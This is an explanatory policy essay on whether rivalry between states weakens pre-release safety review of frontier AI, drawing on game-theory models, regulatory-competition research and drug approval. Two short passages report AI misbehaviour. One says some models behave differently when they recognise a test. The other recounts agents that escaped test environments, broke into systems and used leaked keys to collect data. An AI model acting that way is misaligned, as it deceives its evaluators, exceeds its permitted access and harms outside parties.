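# Does International Competition Weaken the Safety Review of Advanced AI?

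## What safety review is and how foreign rivalry could weaken it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Before a company releases such a model, it normally tests whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and it sometimes lets a government body or an outside organisation run tests too. These checks, together called pre-release review, take time. People in government and industry often make the speed argument, which is that review must be shorter or lighter because a rival country would otherwise gain the lead. The question is whether this argument, and the rivalry behind it, make review less rigorous.

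Foreign rivalry can weaken safety review and has already affected its terms in at least one country, but the evidence for a general decline is thin. In May 2026 President Donald Trump shelved a draft order that, Fortune (2026) reported, would have let companies volunteer their models for government testing up to 90 days before release. Trump said it might get in the way of the American lead over China. The order that followed in June, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), allows up to 30 days. It is less clear whether a shorter review misses more dangers. Drug regulators have worked to deadlines for decades, and researchers still disagree about how the deadlines affected safety. Radaelli found in *The Puzzle of Regulatory Competition* that governments competing for business show little interest in prolonged rounds of cutting standards.

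International rivalry raises three separate questions about safety review: whether rivalry changes the rules, whether the changed rules make review worse, and whether worse review causes more harm than delay would. Someone can answer yes to any one of these and no to the next without contradiction.

### How a pre-release review works

Developers follow no single procedure, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes steps that many of them share. For example, to assess whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, a developer starts with threat modelling, which means working out where a novice would get stuck and what help a model could give at that point. Staff then test the model on fixed sets of questions and tasks related to those sticking points. Next comes red-teaming, in which people or automated systems act as attackers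 and look for ways round the model's refusals. Unlike a fixed test, a red team can change its approach as it learns how the model behaves.

The developer compares the results with thresholds it wrote down beforehand, often as if-then commitments. For example, if the model can give a novice meaningful help, the developer must add stronger security, tighter controls on use and live monitoring. It then weighs the risk that remains with those safeguards in place, sometimes in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Developers commonly publish the main test results in a system card.

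The developer does most of the safety review itself. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, list the main outside reviewers: specialist organisations such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. They estimate that the specialised non-profits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI. How much outside reviewers can find depends on the access the developer gives them. Most can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. A few have had access to the model's written-out reasoning, or to a version without the usual refusals, and almost none have seen its internal workings or its training data.

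A developer usually has several options at the end of a safety review. It can release the model to a small group first, offer it only through an online service that the company controls, add safeguards, or hold it back. In the company policies that Bengio and colleagues summarised in February 2026, Meta's "high" risk tier meant no release and its "critical" tier meant stopping development. In 2025, tests at several companies could not rule out that a new model would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models anyway, with extra safeguards.

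Outside reviewers mostly lack these choices. They can report their findings to the developer, and sometimes to the public, but the developer decides what to do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) disclaims any attempt to mandate requirements, and the American testing arrangement is voluntary too. The European Commission has stronger powers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), its powers to demand information, obtain access to a model or order the recall of a released model were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

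### What makes a review rigorous

A review's rigor has five dimensions: the time allowed, the range of tests, the strength of evidence required, the reviewer's independence, and the power to delay or block release.

Time is the easiest to measure. Brundage and colleagues write that outside reviewers usually get a few weeks at most, and often only days, while certification takes months in aviation, in nuclear safety and even for some lower-risk consumer products. Range means which dangers reviewers look for and how hard they look. Outside reviews concentrate on deception and on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, and they usually examine single uses of a model instead of the extended use it gets after release.

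Strength of evidence is about what a result must establish before anyone relies on it. In older safety-critical industries, a system often has to meet a numerical standard of reliability. AI developers cannot yet offer that kind of assurance, and reviewers often don't write down what counts as a pass. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. A clean result may therefore mean that the model is safe or that the testers ran out of time or skill. Two laboratories can run identical tests and still differ greatly in rigor if one accepts a failure to find problems and the other requires positive evidence that the safeguards work.

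Reviewers are less independent when they need something from the company under review. Outside evaluators need access, and sometimes money, and Brundage and colleagues worry that this discourages unwelcome findings. Companies can also end that access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports in September that the UK institute would not get to test new models from either company. The problem is worse for in-house teams because their employer wants to launch. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that companies design internal evaluations to confirm that a model is ready, when they should be looking for failures. Government testing can also lack independence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under the American order one official, the director of the National Security Agency,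 both sets the classified standard and judges which models meet it.

The power to delay or block matters partly because it protects the other four. With it, a reviewer who runs short of time can withhold approval until the review is finished, rather than having to fit the work to a launch date that somebody else chose.

A rule can stay the same while the review under it gets weaker. Suppose a country requires an outside laboratory to run four sets of tests on every frontier model before release and to publish a report. In the first year, the laboratory gets eight weeks. It spends two weeks setting up its software for the new model, five weeks testing and investigating odd results, and one week writing the report. The next year, a foreign competitor releases a strong model, the developer moves its own launch earlier, and the laboratory gets four weeks. Setup still takes two weeks. If the staff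 cut the writing to half a week, they have a week and a half left for testing, or 30% of what they had before.

The laboratory still runs all four sets of tests and publishes its report, so someone who only reads the rule or counts the tests will find no difference between the two years. But the laboratory no longer follows up by repeating runs, retrying an attack that nearly worked, or calling a biologist about a suspicious answer.

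Halving the time cut testing by more than half because set-up takes a fixed amount of time, and real reviewers do face similar constraints. Brundage and colleagues mention software faults that appear only after hours of running, very low limits on how fast testers may query a model, and developers who change the model partway through, so that earlier results no longer count. But if the laboratory had automated its set-up and doubled its staff, four weeks might have allowed as much testing as eight did the year before. A shorter window is a reason to look more closely at a review, but it doesn't by itself prove that the review got worse.

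### Two kinds of competition

"International competition" can mean two things. Governments may compete to attract or keep firms. A country then worries that slow review will lead a developer to move its laboratories abroad or launch its products there first. States may also compete to reach a capability first, for military or economic advantage. A country then worries, even if no firm would leave, that the weeks it spends on review will let a rival get there sooner.

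The argument about speed usually concerns the race to build more capable AI. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, lobbied against the American draft order in May 2026. According to Lawfare, the concern was that voluntary review would become licensing, slow American development and give China the lead. Smuha (2021), in *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'*, similarly distinguished between countries racing to benefit from AI and countries competing over how to regulate it.

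Most research on regulatory competition is about governments competing for firms and investment, and its findings might not carry over to rivalry over AI, for several reasons. It often finds that firms seldom choose a location because of regulation. Radaelli, for example, quotes a survey which concluded that environmental rules have no significant effect on where companies invest. That can reassure a government that fears losing factories, but not one that fears a rival's progress, because that fear doesn't depend on firms moving.

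The stakes can also seem higher than in competition for investment. A country that loses one investment can win the next, but if its leaders believe that whoever reaches some AI capability first will keep a lasting advantage, even a month's delay may seem impossible to make up. Whether that belief is true hardly matters for predicting what they do to safety review. They may also have to guess how far ahead a rival is, because a foreign laboratory's progress, unlike a foreign statute, is partly secret. A government can therefore cut its own review in response to a lead that doesn't exist.

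The published research cannot settle whether a contest over capability is better or worse for review than a contest for factories. A state that plans to rely on a model for its defence has its own reasons to find the model's faults first and to prevent its theft, while a government competing for factories has no equivalent motive.

When a safety review gets shorter, it is often hard to tell how much of the change is due to foreign rivalry, because companies also face ordinary commercial competition. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less careful competitor. That competitor may be in the same city. Lancieri's *AI regulation* treats companies, as well as countries, as strategic actors in the international contest over AI rules. A company that wants to launch early for commercial reasons can give a patriotic reason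 for doing so.

### Races to the bottom and to the top

A race to the bottom is a successive lowering of standards by governments, each responding to the others, to a level all of them like less than the one they started from. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither defected. With invented numbers, where a higher score is better for that country:

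| | Country B keeps strict review | Country B relaxes review |
|---|---|---|
| Country A keeps strict review | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
| Country A relaxes review | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

If B stays strict, A gets 4 by relaxing and 3 by staying strict. If B relaxes, A gets 2 by relaxing and 1 by staying strict. A does better by relaxing in either case, and the same is true for B, so both relax and get 2 each. They would get 3 each if both stayed strict. An agreement to stay strict would fix this if each could trust the other to keep it.

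In a race to the top, governments or firms raise their standards in response to one another. Radaelli traces the idea to the political scientist David Vogel, who called it the California effect. When standards rise in a large market, other countries raise theirs so that their producers can keep selling there. Companies that already have to meet the stricter standards often support their spread, because foreign competitors would then face the same costs.

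Both definitions require other governments to respond, so one government's deregulation is not by itself a race to the bottom. A government may cut a rule because a newly elected party dislikes it, because an industry lobbied well, or because the rule never did much good. Radaelli gives the example of European telecommunications and electricity, where governments rewrote their rules to introduce competition between companies, not because competition between national rulebooks forced them to. To show a race to the bottom, one would need evidence that other governments lowered their standards in response and that they would all have preferred to keep the standards they had.

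The requirement excludes one way that rivalry could weaken AI review. A state competing over capability reacts to its rival's models and may pay little attention to its rival's rules. It could shorten its own review while the rival's rules stayed the same or even became stricter. Rivalry would then have weakened review without a race to the bottom, and an observer who looks only for matching cuts in two countries would miss it.

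Radaelli would drop the words "top" and "bottom" because they imply that one standard is better than the other. The objection has some merit, since a country that abolishes a useless test has moved "down" but lost nothing. The five dimensions describe how thorough a review is, not whether a more thorough review is worthwhile.

### Why drug approval serves as a comparison

No country has reviewed enough frontier models for anyone to compare hurried reviews with unhurried ones, but drug regulation allows a similar comparison. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before anyone can sell it, and since 1992 it has worked to fixed review deadlines in return for fees from the industry. It has made thousands of decisions, and its failures can be identified later, when it adds severe warnings to a drug's label or the drug leaves the market because of the harm it causes.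 Researchers can therefore check whether drugs approved just before a deadline caused more problems than the rest.

AI safety reviews have no set length of time and often no written standard for passing. Bengio and colleagues point out that patchy incident reporting makes it hard to tell how well current practices reduce risk. There have also been few frontier releases.

Drug approval also appeals to people who design AI policy because it gives the reviewer a veto. *Certified Safe* (2024) urges governments to consider an approval system for frontier AI, using the FDA as a reference point. Brundage and colleagues note that the United States began requiring approval before sale only after a medicine, sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people in 1937, and that the thalidomide tragedy of 1957–1961 led to the further requirement that drugs be shown to work.

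The comparison has limits. A pill's chemistry stays the same after approval, while AI developers keep changing their models, often without letting outside reviewers examine the changes first. Most AI reviewers also lack the FDA's power to refuse approval. And drug review deadlines did not arise from a race between states to develop a capability first. The drug record can therefore help us judge how time pressure affects a review, but not whether foreign rivalry creates that pressure.

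## The case that rivalry between states weakens review

People who think foreign rivalry weakens safety review argue mostly from incentives, because there have been too few frontier releases to argue from results. The legal scholar Abiri (2025) states their conclusion in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*: "each nation's sprint for advantage guarantees collective vulnerability". On this view, a government can care about safety and understand the danger, and still cut its own review because of what it expects its rival to do.

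The first of the argument's four premises is that leading is valuable. Chatham House, a British think tank, describes the prize as AI so capable that its owner would have a strategic advantage no rival could match. The premise also holds for a smaller prize, as long as coming first is worth clearly more than coming second.

The second premise is that review takes time. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in 2025, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

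Third, a state that allows a bad release suffers only part of the harm, and the rest falls on other countries. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, people everywhere are in danger.

Fourth, rival states cannot trust each other to wait. In January 2025 David Sacks complained that President Biden's order on AI had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and gave his own answer, "Obviously not." A treaty might help, but Chatham House argues that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. It also argues that the United States sees no reason to bind its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home. This explains why the two countries have no agreement, but it doesn't show that either reviews its own models less carefully as a result.

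### A game between two states

A small game with invented numbers shows how the premises fit together. Two states compete for a lead worth 10 to either of them, and they split that value equally if they move at the same speed. A quick review misses more dangers than a thorough one, which lowers the payoff of the state that runs it by 3 and its rival's by 2.

If both review thoroughly, each gets 5. If only A hurries, A gets the whole 10 but loses 3 from its own quick review and ends with 7, while B gets nothing, loses 2 from the harm A's release causes, and ends with −2. If both hurry, each gets 5 but loses 3 from its own quick review and 2 from the other's, and ends with 0.

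| | B reviews thoroughly | B reviews quickly |
|---|---|---|
| A reviews thoroughly | A 5, B 5 | A −2, B 7 |
| A reviews quickly | A 7, B −2 | A 0, B 0 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma again. A gets 2 more by hurrying than by being thorough, whether B is thorough (7 instead of 5) or hurries (0 instead of −2), and the same is true for B. So both hurry and get 0, when they could have had 5 each by being thorough.

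Each quick review causes 5 units of harm in total, but the state that runs it bears only 3 because the rest falls abroad. If it bore all 5, it would gain nothing by hurrying.

The weakest premise is the one about time, because the game lets a single quick review decide the whole race. Suppose the equal split means an even chance of leading, and a quick review raises A's chance only from 50% to 60%. A then gains 1 and loses 3, so it should be thorough. With these numbers, hurrying is worthwhile only if it raises A's chance of leading above 80%. A few weeks of testing will rarely matter that much in a race that lasts for years, although they might if both states are about to reach the same milestone.

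Distrust is also a weaker obstacle if the states face the same choice with every new generation of models. Suppose each will hurry forever once it sees the other hurry. A state that hurries first gets 7 once and 0 afterwards, while a state gets 5 every time if neither hurries. A state therefore does better by not hurrying if the chance of another round is more than two in seven, or about 29%.

*The IAEA Solution*, a paper by Stafford and Trager, describes another kind of pact that can hold without an enforcer, in which the lagging state agrees not to pursue one type of technology and the leading state shares other discoveries in return. But a pact is hard to keep if a state can cheat unseen. Everyone can see when a country's companies release a model, while it is much harder to see how thoroughly anyone tested it.

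### How much safety a racer gives up

A developer can cut its precautions by a little or a lot, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

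A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity toward its rivals. When *e* is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more the race depends on differences in skill, and when µ is small, a team can win by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues then solved for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. With enmity at 1 and µ at 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

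| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams add so much danger in the first row because each team has less to lose by cutting corners. A team that trims its safety slightly gains if the trim turns a loss into a win, but if it would have won anyway, it only ends up with a less safe AI. It would have won anyway half the time in a race of two teams, but only a fifth of the time in a race of five. The gain from trimming is the same in both races, so teams in the larger race trim more.

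More surprisingly, disaster can be more likely in the model when teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose two teams at enmity 1 have this information. The weaker one drops all its precautions, so its score equals its capability. The stronger one can then take precautions only up to the size of its lead. If it leads by 0.3, it sets its safety at 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take risks while strong teams are careful. This makes a reckless winner less likely, because a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too.

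Lower enmity always reduces the risk of disaster in this model. Halving it cuts the two-team risks from 33% to 19% and from 42% to 23%. Having fewer teams usually reduces the risk too, but it can increase the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five, because the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five.

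Nobody has measured µ or enmity for AI, so the percentages show the direction of the pressures but can't be used as forecasts. The model's most doubtful assumption is that the highest score always wins. Any extra speed can then decide the race, which gives teams a strong reason to skimp on safety. The model also has no regulator with the power to stop a release, so it describes what developers would do without the outside check that many people want pre-release review to provide.

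### Luck, secrecy and lagging states

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a model of a race between two states. The state that performs better is more likely to win but can still lose, and its chance of winning depends partly on what the paper calls decisiveness. A state whose performance is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins about 55% of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and about 88% at a decisiveness of 10.

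States cut more corners when the race is more decisive, as one would expect from the two-state game. Luck also changes how information affects safety. If states can see each other's capabilities, one that is far behind may stop trying, while two that are close cut safety sharply. The first effect is stronger in less decisive races, so it is safer there for states to know each other's position than to know only their own. In one set of simulations, this changed at a decisiveness of 6, where a state with a performance advantage of 0.2 wins 77% of the time.

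They also find that a democracy that minds disasters more than its rival will still choose less safety when competing with an autocracy than with another democracy. When the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, both states take fewer precautions because each benefits less from its own care.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This is a good example of a state racing against a lead that didn't exist, but we can't tell from missile counts whether American engineers tested their missiles less carefully.

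The development of the atomic bomb bears more directly on safety review. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published their results openly. As the estimates narrowed and a bomb looked achievable, governments turned to secrecy and spent far more. The physicist Edward Teller feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. The team's calculations showed that this was improbable, but Teller and his colleagues were still worried when the United States tested the bomb in 1945. The safety review still took place, but rivalry with Germany may have made officials accept weaker evidence than some of the reviewers wanted.

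Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), study states that can wait until they understand a technology better. When hostility is moderate, or the lagging state is not very capable, it holds back unless it catches up. When hostility is high and the lagging state is fairly close behind, it gambles on a risky technology because it has little hope of winning otherwise. In that second case, the shared risk falls if the lagging state catches up.

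This differs from the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where a close race between rivals who know each other's strength is the most dangerous kind. Teams in that model choose only once. If states can wait and learn, one that has caught up still has a good chance of winning later with a safer version. Which model fits AI better depends on whether waiting helps developers learn how to make their systems safe. If they learn little, a state that has caught up has less reason to wait.

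*Safety Not Guaranteed* also warns that if states are holding back a technology because it is too dangerous, research that makes it somewhat safer may tempt them to use it. That use can cancel the safety benefit or even raise the total risk. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would help with biological weapons. This could be an example, but it's hard to know whether the companies would have held the models back without the safeguards.

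### When firms rush and when they wait

Competition can also slow a release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each deploy their AI now or test it privately and decide later. A firm that goes first wins more of the market. Its release also shows everyone whether its AI is safe, which gives a clue about the other firm's AI because the two firms use similar methods. If an AI turns out to be unsafe, the firm that deployed it pays for only part of the harm.

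Choi and colleagues compare what the firms do with what would earn them the most together. If private tests are perfectly reliable, the firms learn nothing from early deployment and would earn the most together if both waited. But each wants to take the market from the other, so both may deploy too soon. This is more likely when the advantage of going first is larger, and when the two AIs are more alike.

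Suppose private tests are poor and the two AIs are so alike that either both are safe or neither is. Each firm would like the other to deploy first and take the risk. Sometimes only one firm deploys, or neither does, even though they would earn more together if both did. The authors call this "insufficient entry", judging only by the firms' profits. If an unsafe AI would do great harm to society, they find that society is usually better off when neither firm deploys early.

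As the probability that the AI is unsafe rises, the firms in the model first rush to deploy, then wait for each other. When the probability is high enough, neither deploys early, just as if they were cooperating, and each decides later based on its private tests. Competition therefore leads to earlier releases mainly at the lower risk levels in the model.

In other cases, a firm rushes only because it expects the other firm to rush, which the paper attributes to fear of missing out. A promise to wait might then be enough to stop the other firm from rushing, if that firm believed it. In the two-state game, by contrast, a promise from B to be thorough would only increase A's gain from hurrying.

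The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe AI after the first period and that no further harm follows. This is plausible for an AI that a company runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall the copies once an AI's weights have leaked, as those of Meta's LLaMA did in March 2023. The model also describes firms in a market, where everyone finds out if a product fails. A state that uses AI for its military can hide its failures, in which case its rival learns little by letting it go first.

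### The beliefs behind deregulation

In these models, leading is worth a lot and caution slows a competitor down. Abiri questions both assumptions. Abiri uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the doctrine that a country should put off oversight until it has secured the lead. The doctrine makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, oversight slows developers enough to matter, and getting there first adds more to a country's security than a hasty release takes away. Abiri argues that all three beliefs are wrong.

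American and Chinese models converged quickly, which is evidence against a lasting lead. On Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by which answers users prefer, the best American model was 9.3% ahead of the best Chinese one in January 2024 and 1.7% ahead in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI. But these figures are almost two years old, and the ranking may miss a gap in military or scientific ability.

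It is also unclear whether a shrinking lead makes governments more careful. A government with a two-month lead may worry more about spending a month on testing than one with a two-year lead. But if leads keep disappearing, the states will face the same choice with the next generation of models, and repetition made cooperation worthwhile in the two-state game.

Abiri's evidence that oversight causes little delay is weaker, because none of it measures how long it takes to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. IBM reported that common standards for recording where data comes from cut by 58% the time it needed to clear outside data for use. A British scheme that let financial firms try out new products under supervision shortened authorisation by 40%. In a survey, 57% of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main thing that would help the digital asset market grow.

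To show that China does regulate AI, Abiri notes that a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by about six months. This is a good reply to Sacks's "Obviously not", but it also weakens Abiri's own case by suggesting that review can be slow. Abiri adds that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once the paperwork was standardised, so the delay seems to depend a lot on how a government organises the review.

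The strongest security argument for speed is that democracies must build the most powerful AI first, or authoritarian states will use it to entrench surveillance and control. Abiri replies that being first doesn't keep a technology in safe hands, because rivals can steal or copy it and remove its safeguards. How strong this reply is depends on how well companies can protect their model weights. If they can protect them for a year or two, being first might matter a great deal. But then somebody has to check that the protection works, which is a reason for careful review.

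Even if Abiri is right on all three points, rivalry could still weaken review, because officials act on what they believe. The article quotes OpenAI, Google and many politicians using China as a reason for lighter rules, and President Trump cited American leadership when he rescinded Biden's order in 2025. This is good evidence that the speed argument is popular, but weaker evidence that it changes what governments do. Abiri thinks the argument survives because it suits companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story. If so, some of them would push for lighter review even if China had no AI industry, and rivalry would be less to blame.

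### What AI experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", which covers developers or state-like actors that rush AI out for strategic or economic advantage.

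The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated the expected severity of competitive dynamics at 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, tied for highest with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. If governments and organisations carried on as they were, the experts put the chance of competitive dynamics causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, at 16.6% on average. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the estimate fell to about 7%, one of the largest drops in the study. The experts seem to think that governments and companies can do something about racing, but the study didn't specify the precautions, so they may have had different policies in mind.

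These numbers are probably high. The experts rated only risks in their own fields, and people who study a danger may be more worried about it than others. When everyone on the panel picked the three risks that concerned them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more concerned than their colleagues.

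For the question of review, the bigger difficulty is that the definition the experts read already included the claim that racing increases the risk of releasing unsafe systems. The experts were judging how much harm this would do. They were not asked separately whether racing makes safety reviews worse, or whether a foreign rival adds to the pressure from a domestic competitor.

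## Two opposing views: rivalry can raise standards, and faster review can be better

Some critics of the argument that rivalry weakens review say that competition between countries often leaves standards unchanged or raises them. Others accept that rivalry makes review shorter or lighter, and think it should, because delay also does harm and it matters which country leads.

### The California effect

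The California effect, in which strict rules spread from a large market to the places that sell to it, is mainly about trade in goods. David Vogel described it in *Trading Up* (1995) and named it after California, which had led other American states in regulating car emissions since the early 1970s.

Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, describe how strict standards can spread between countries. A large market sets a strict standard for a product, such as a limit on exhaust fumes, and bars imports that don't meet it. Foreign manufacturers redesign the product to keep selling there. They then prefer to make one version for home and export, because longer production runs are cheaper. A stricter rule at home would also hurt local competitors that have never had to meet one. So the exporters lobby their own government for the stricter rule, and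 the government is more willing to agree because they have already paid for the change.

Something like this happened with German cars in the 1980s. Public worry about acid rain had already led the German government to seek tighter exhaust limits across the European Community. German manufacturers exported many cars to the United States, where the limits were stricter, so they already knew how to meet them. Raising European limits closer to American ones gave them at least a temporary advantage over some European rivals, which strengthened the government's support for the change.

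The effect needs a large market, because a small one isn't worth a redesign. It also needs a rule about the product itself. If a country only limits the smoke from its own factories, foreign firms can keep selling there without changing anything.

Perkins and Neumayer tested the idea on developing countries. Those that exported more cars and car parts to countries with strict emission rules tended to have stricter rules, as did those with more foreign investment in their car industry. But cars are a favourable case, and earlier studies of trade in general had mixed results. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, studied what American states spent on cutting pollution between 1977 and 1994 and found at best a minor role for California. Their measure covers overall spending, though, while Vogel's argument is about products that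 cross borders. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, the introductory essay to a volume of research on Vogel's question, reports some movement towards stricter standards but continued differences between countries.

### The Brussels effect

Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, makes a similar argument about the European Union. In Vogel's account, foreign governments change their laws, but Bradford points out that standards can rise even if those laws stay the same. If a company finds it simplest to follow EU rules everywhere, its customers in other countries get the EU standard without any action by their own governments. Bradford calls this the de facto Brussels effect. The de jure Brussels effect is when other governments adopt EU-style rules as law.

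In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), Bradford listed five conditions. The place that makes the rules needs a market that companies can't afford to leave, officials with the skill to write and enforce rules, and the political will to make them strict. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally, companies must find it impossible or unprofitable to follow different rules in different places. This can be for legal reasons, since two global companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another, for technical reasons, or because a second version costs too much.

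Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company earns 30 in the EU and 70 elsewhere, and that making its product comply with EU rules costs 10. Keeping a second, non-compliant version for the rest of the world costs another 8. Selling the compliant version there instead loses 5, because some customers find it slower. The company would earn the most, 85, by selling the compliant version everywhere, compared with 82 from selling two versions and 70 from leaving the EU. If the second version cost only 2, selling both would earn 88, and the rest of the world would get the non-compliant one. If instead EU sales were worth only 8, complying would earn at most 63, and the company would leave.

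### Applying the Brussels effect to AI

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether the EU's AI Act, then a proposal, would spread in this way. They thought parts of it probably would, because the EU market is large and a fairly small number of multinational companies serve much of it.

Their most useful point is that a rule is more likely to spread beyond Europe if complying with it requires changes early in development. A company that wants to follow such a rule only in Europe must split the project near the start and maintain two systems from then on, which they call "early forking". If a rule only requires a notice telling users that they are talking to a machine, the company can show it in Europe and leave it out elsewhere. They therefore expected requirements on risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity to spread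 more than notices to users. They also thought that developers of general-purpose models might follow EU rules everywhere, so that products built on those models would comply by default.

This is encouraging for safety review, because if a developer tests whether its model can help someone make a pathogen, the result applies in every country. But a developer can easily vary the release date by country. It could launch a model in the United States in March and in Europe in June, once the European review is finished. All its users would get the same version, but most would get it before the review was complete.

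The best objection is that regulators cannot use market access to influence AI that nobody sells in their market, such as models that armed forces build for themselves or that companies use only in their own laboratories. The two main rivals may also have little market power over each other's developers. Siegmann and Anderljung doubted that China's rules would change products elsewhere, because companies often make separate products for China already. They also doubted that American rules would, because the United States was unlikely to be stricter than the EU.

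Bradford would answer that a third market can raise standards even while great powers disagree, because companies can converge on its stricter standard without any agreement between governments. That is plausible for a chatbot sold in Paris and New York, but much less so for the military systems that worry rival states most.

### Testing for self-protection

A state also has reasons beyond markets to test AI, since an unsafe model may harm the country that builds it. In the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue that the United States doesn't have to trust China, or slow down, to want AI-enabled cyber incidents contained before they spread through shared software and supply chains, and China has the same interest.

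The two-state game described earlier can include this motive. In that game, a quick review lowered the payoff of the state that ran it by 3, and both states hurried. Suppose the reduction is 6 instead and nothing else changes, so the lead is still worth 10 and a quick review still lowers the other state's payoff by 2.

| | B reviews thoroughly | B reviews quickly |
|---|---|---|
| A reviews thoroughly | A 5, B 5 | A −2, B 4 |
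| A reviews quickly | A 4, B −2 | A −3, B −3 |

If B is thorough, A gets 5 by being thorough and 4 by hurrying. If B hurries, A gets −2 by being thorough and −3 by hurrying. A does better by being thorough in either case, and so does B, so each gets 5 without needing a treaty or trust. This holds only while a state's own loss from hurrying is greater than 5, the amount that hurrying gains it in the race.

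AI failures can set back the developer's own country, and this is easier to see than it was a year ago. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that over the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and used access keys they found online to collect American census data. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release then delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. If careful testing prevents setbacks like these, it may slow a country only slightly, or even save time. But the agents also got into a Medicare statistics portal and a parks app in Australia, and the United States bore little of that harm.

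Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that Chinese officials so concerned with control also have little reason to let autonomous machines operate unchecked if that could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. China and the United States have also found a small common interest. According to Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, the White House announced in September that the two governments would set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, although neither agreed to slow down.

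The self-protection argument is weaker if leaders underestimate the harm from a quick review, because they act on the harm they expect. A rival's new model is in the news today, while an accident is uncertain and may come after the next election. If leaders think a quick review will lower their payoff by 3 when it will really lower it by 6, both states hurry and both end up with −3, worse than the 0 they got in the original game. An accident may lead them to correct this mistake, but only after it has done some damage. Self-protection also gives states more reason to test their models than to publish the results, because a state that finds a dangerous ability in its own model may prefer to keep quiet about it.

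### The two errors of a reviewer

People who favour lighter review point out that a reviewer can err by approving something harmful or by delaying something useful. The harm from a bad release is usually easier to see. If a model helps criminals shut down a hospital's computers, journalists can interview the patients and name the company that released it. But if a long review holds back a model that would have helped a doctor spot a tumour, neither the doctor nor the patient will know. A reviewer who hears only about harmful releases may become too cautious, as critics of drug regulators have complained for decades.

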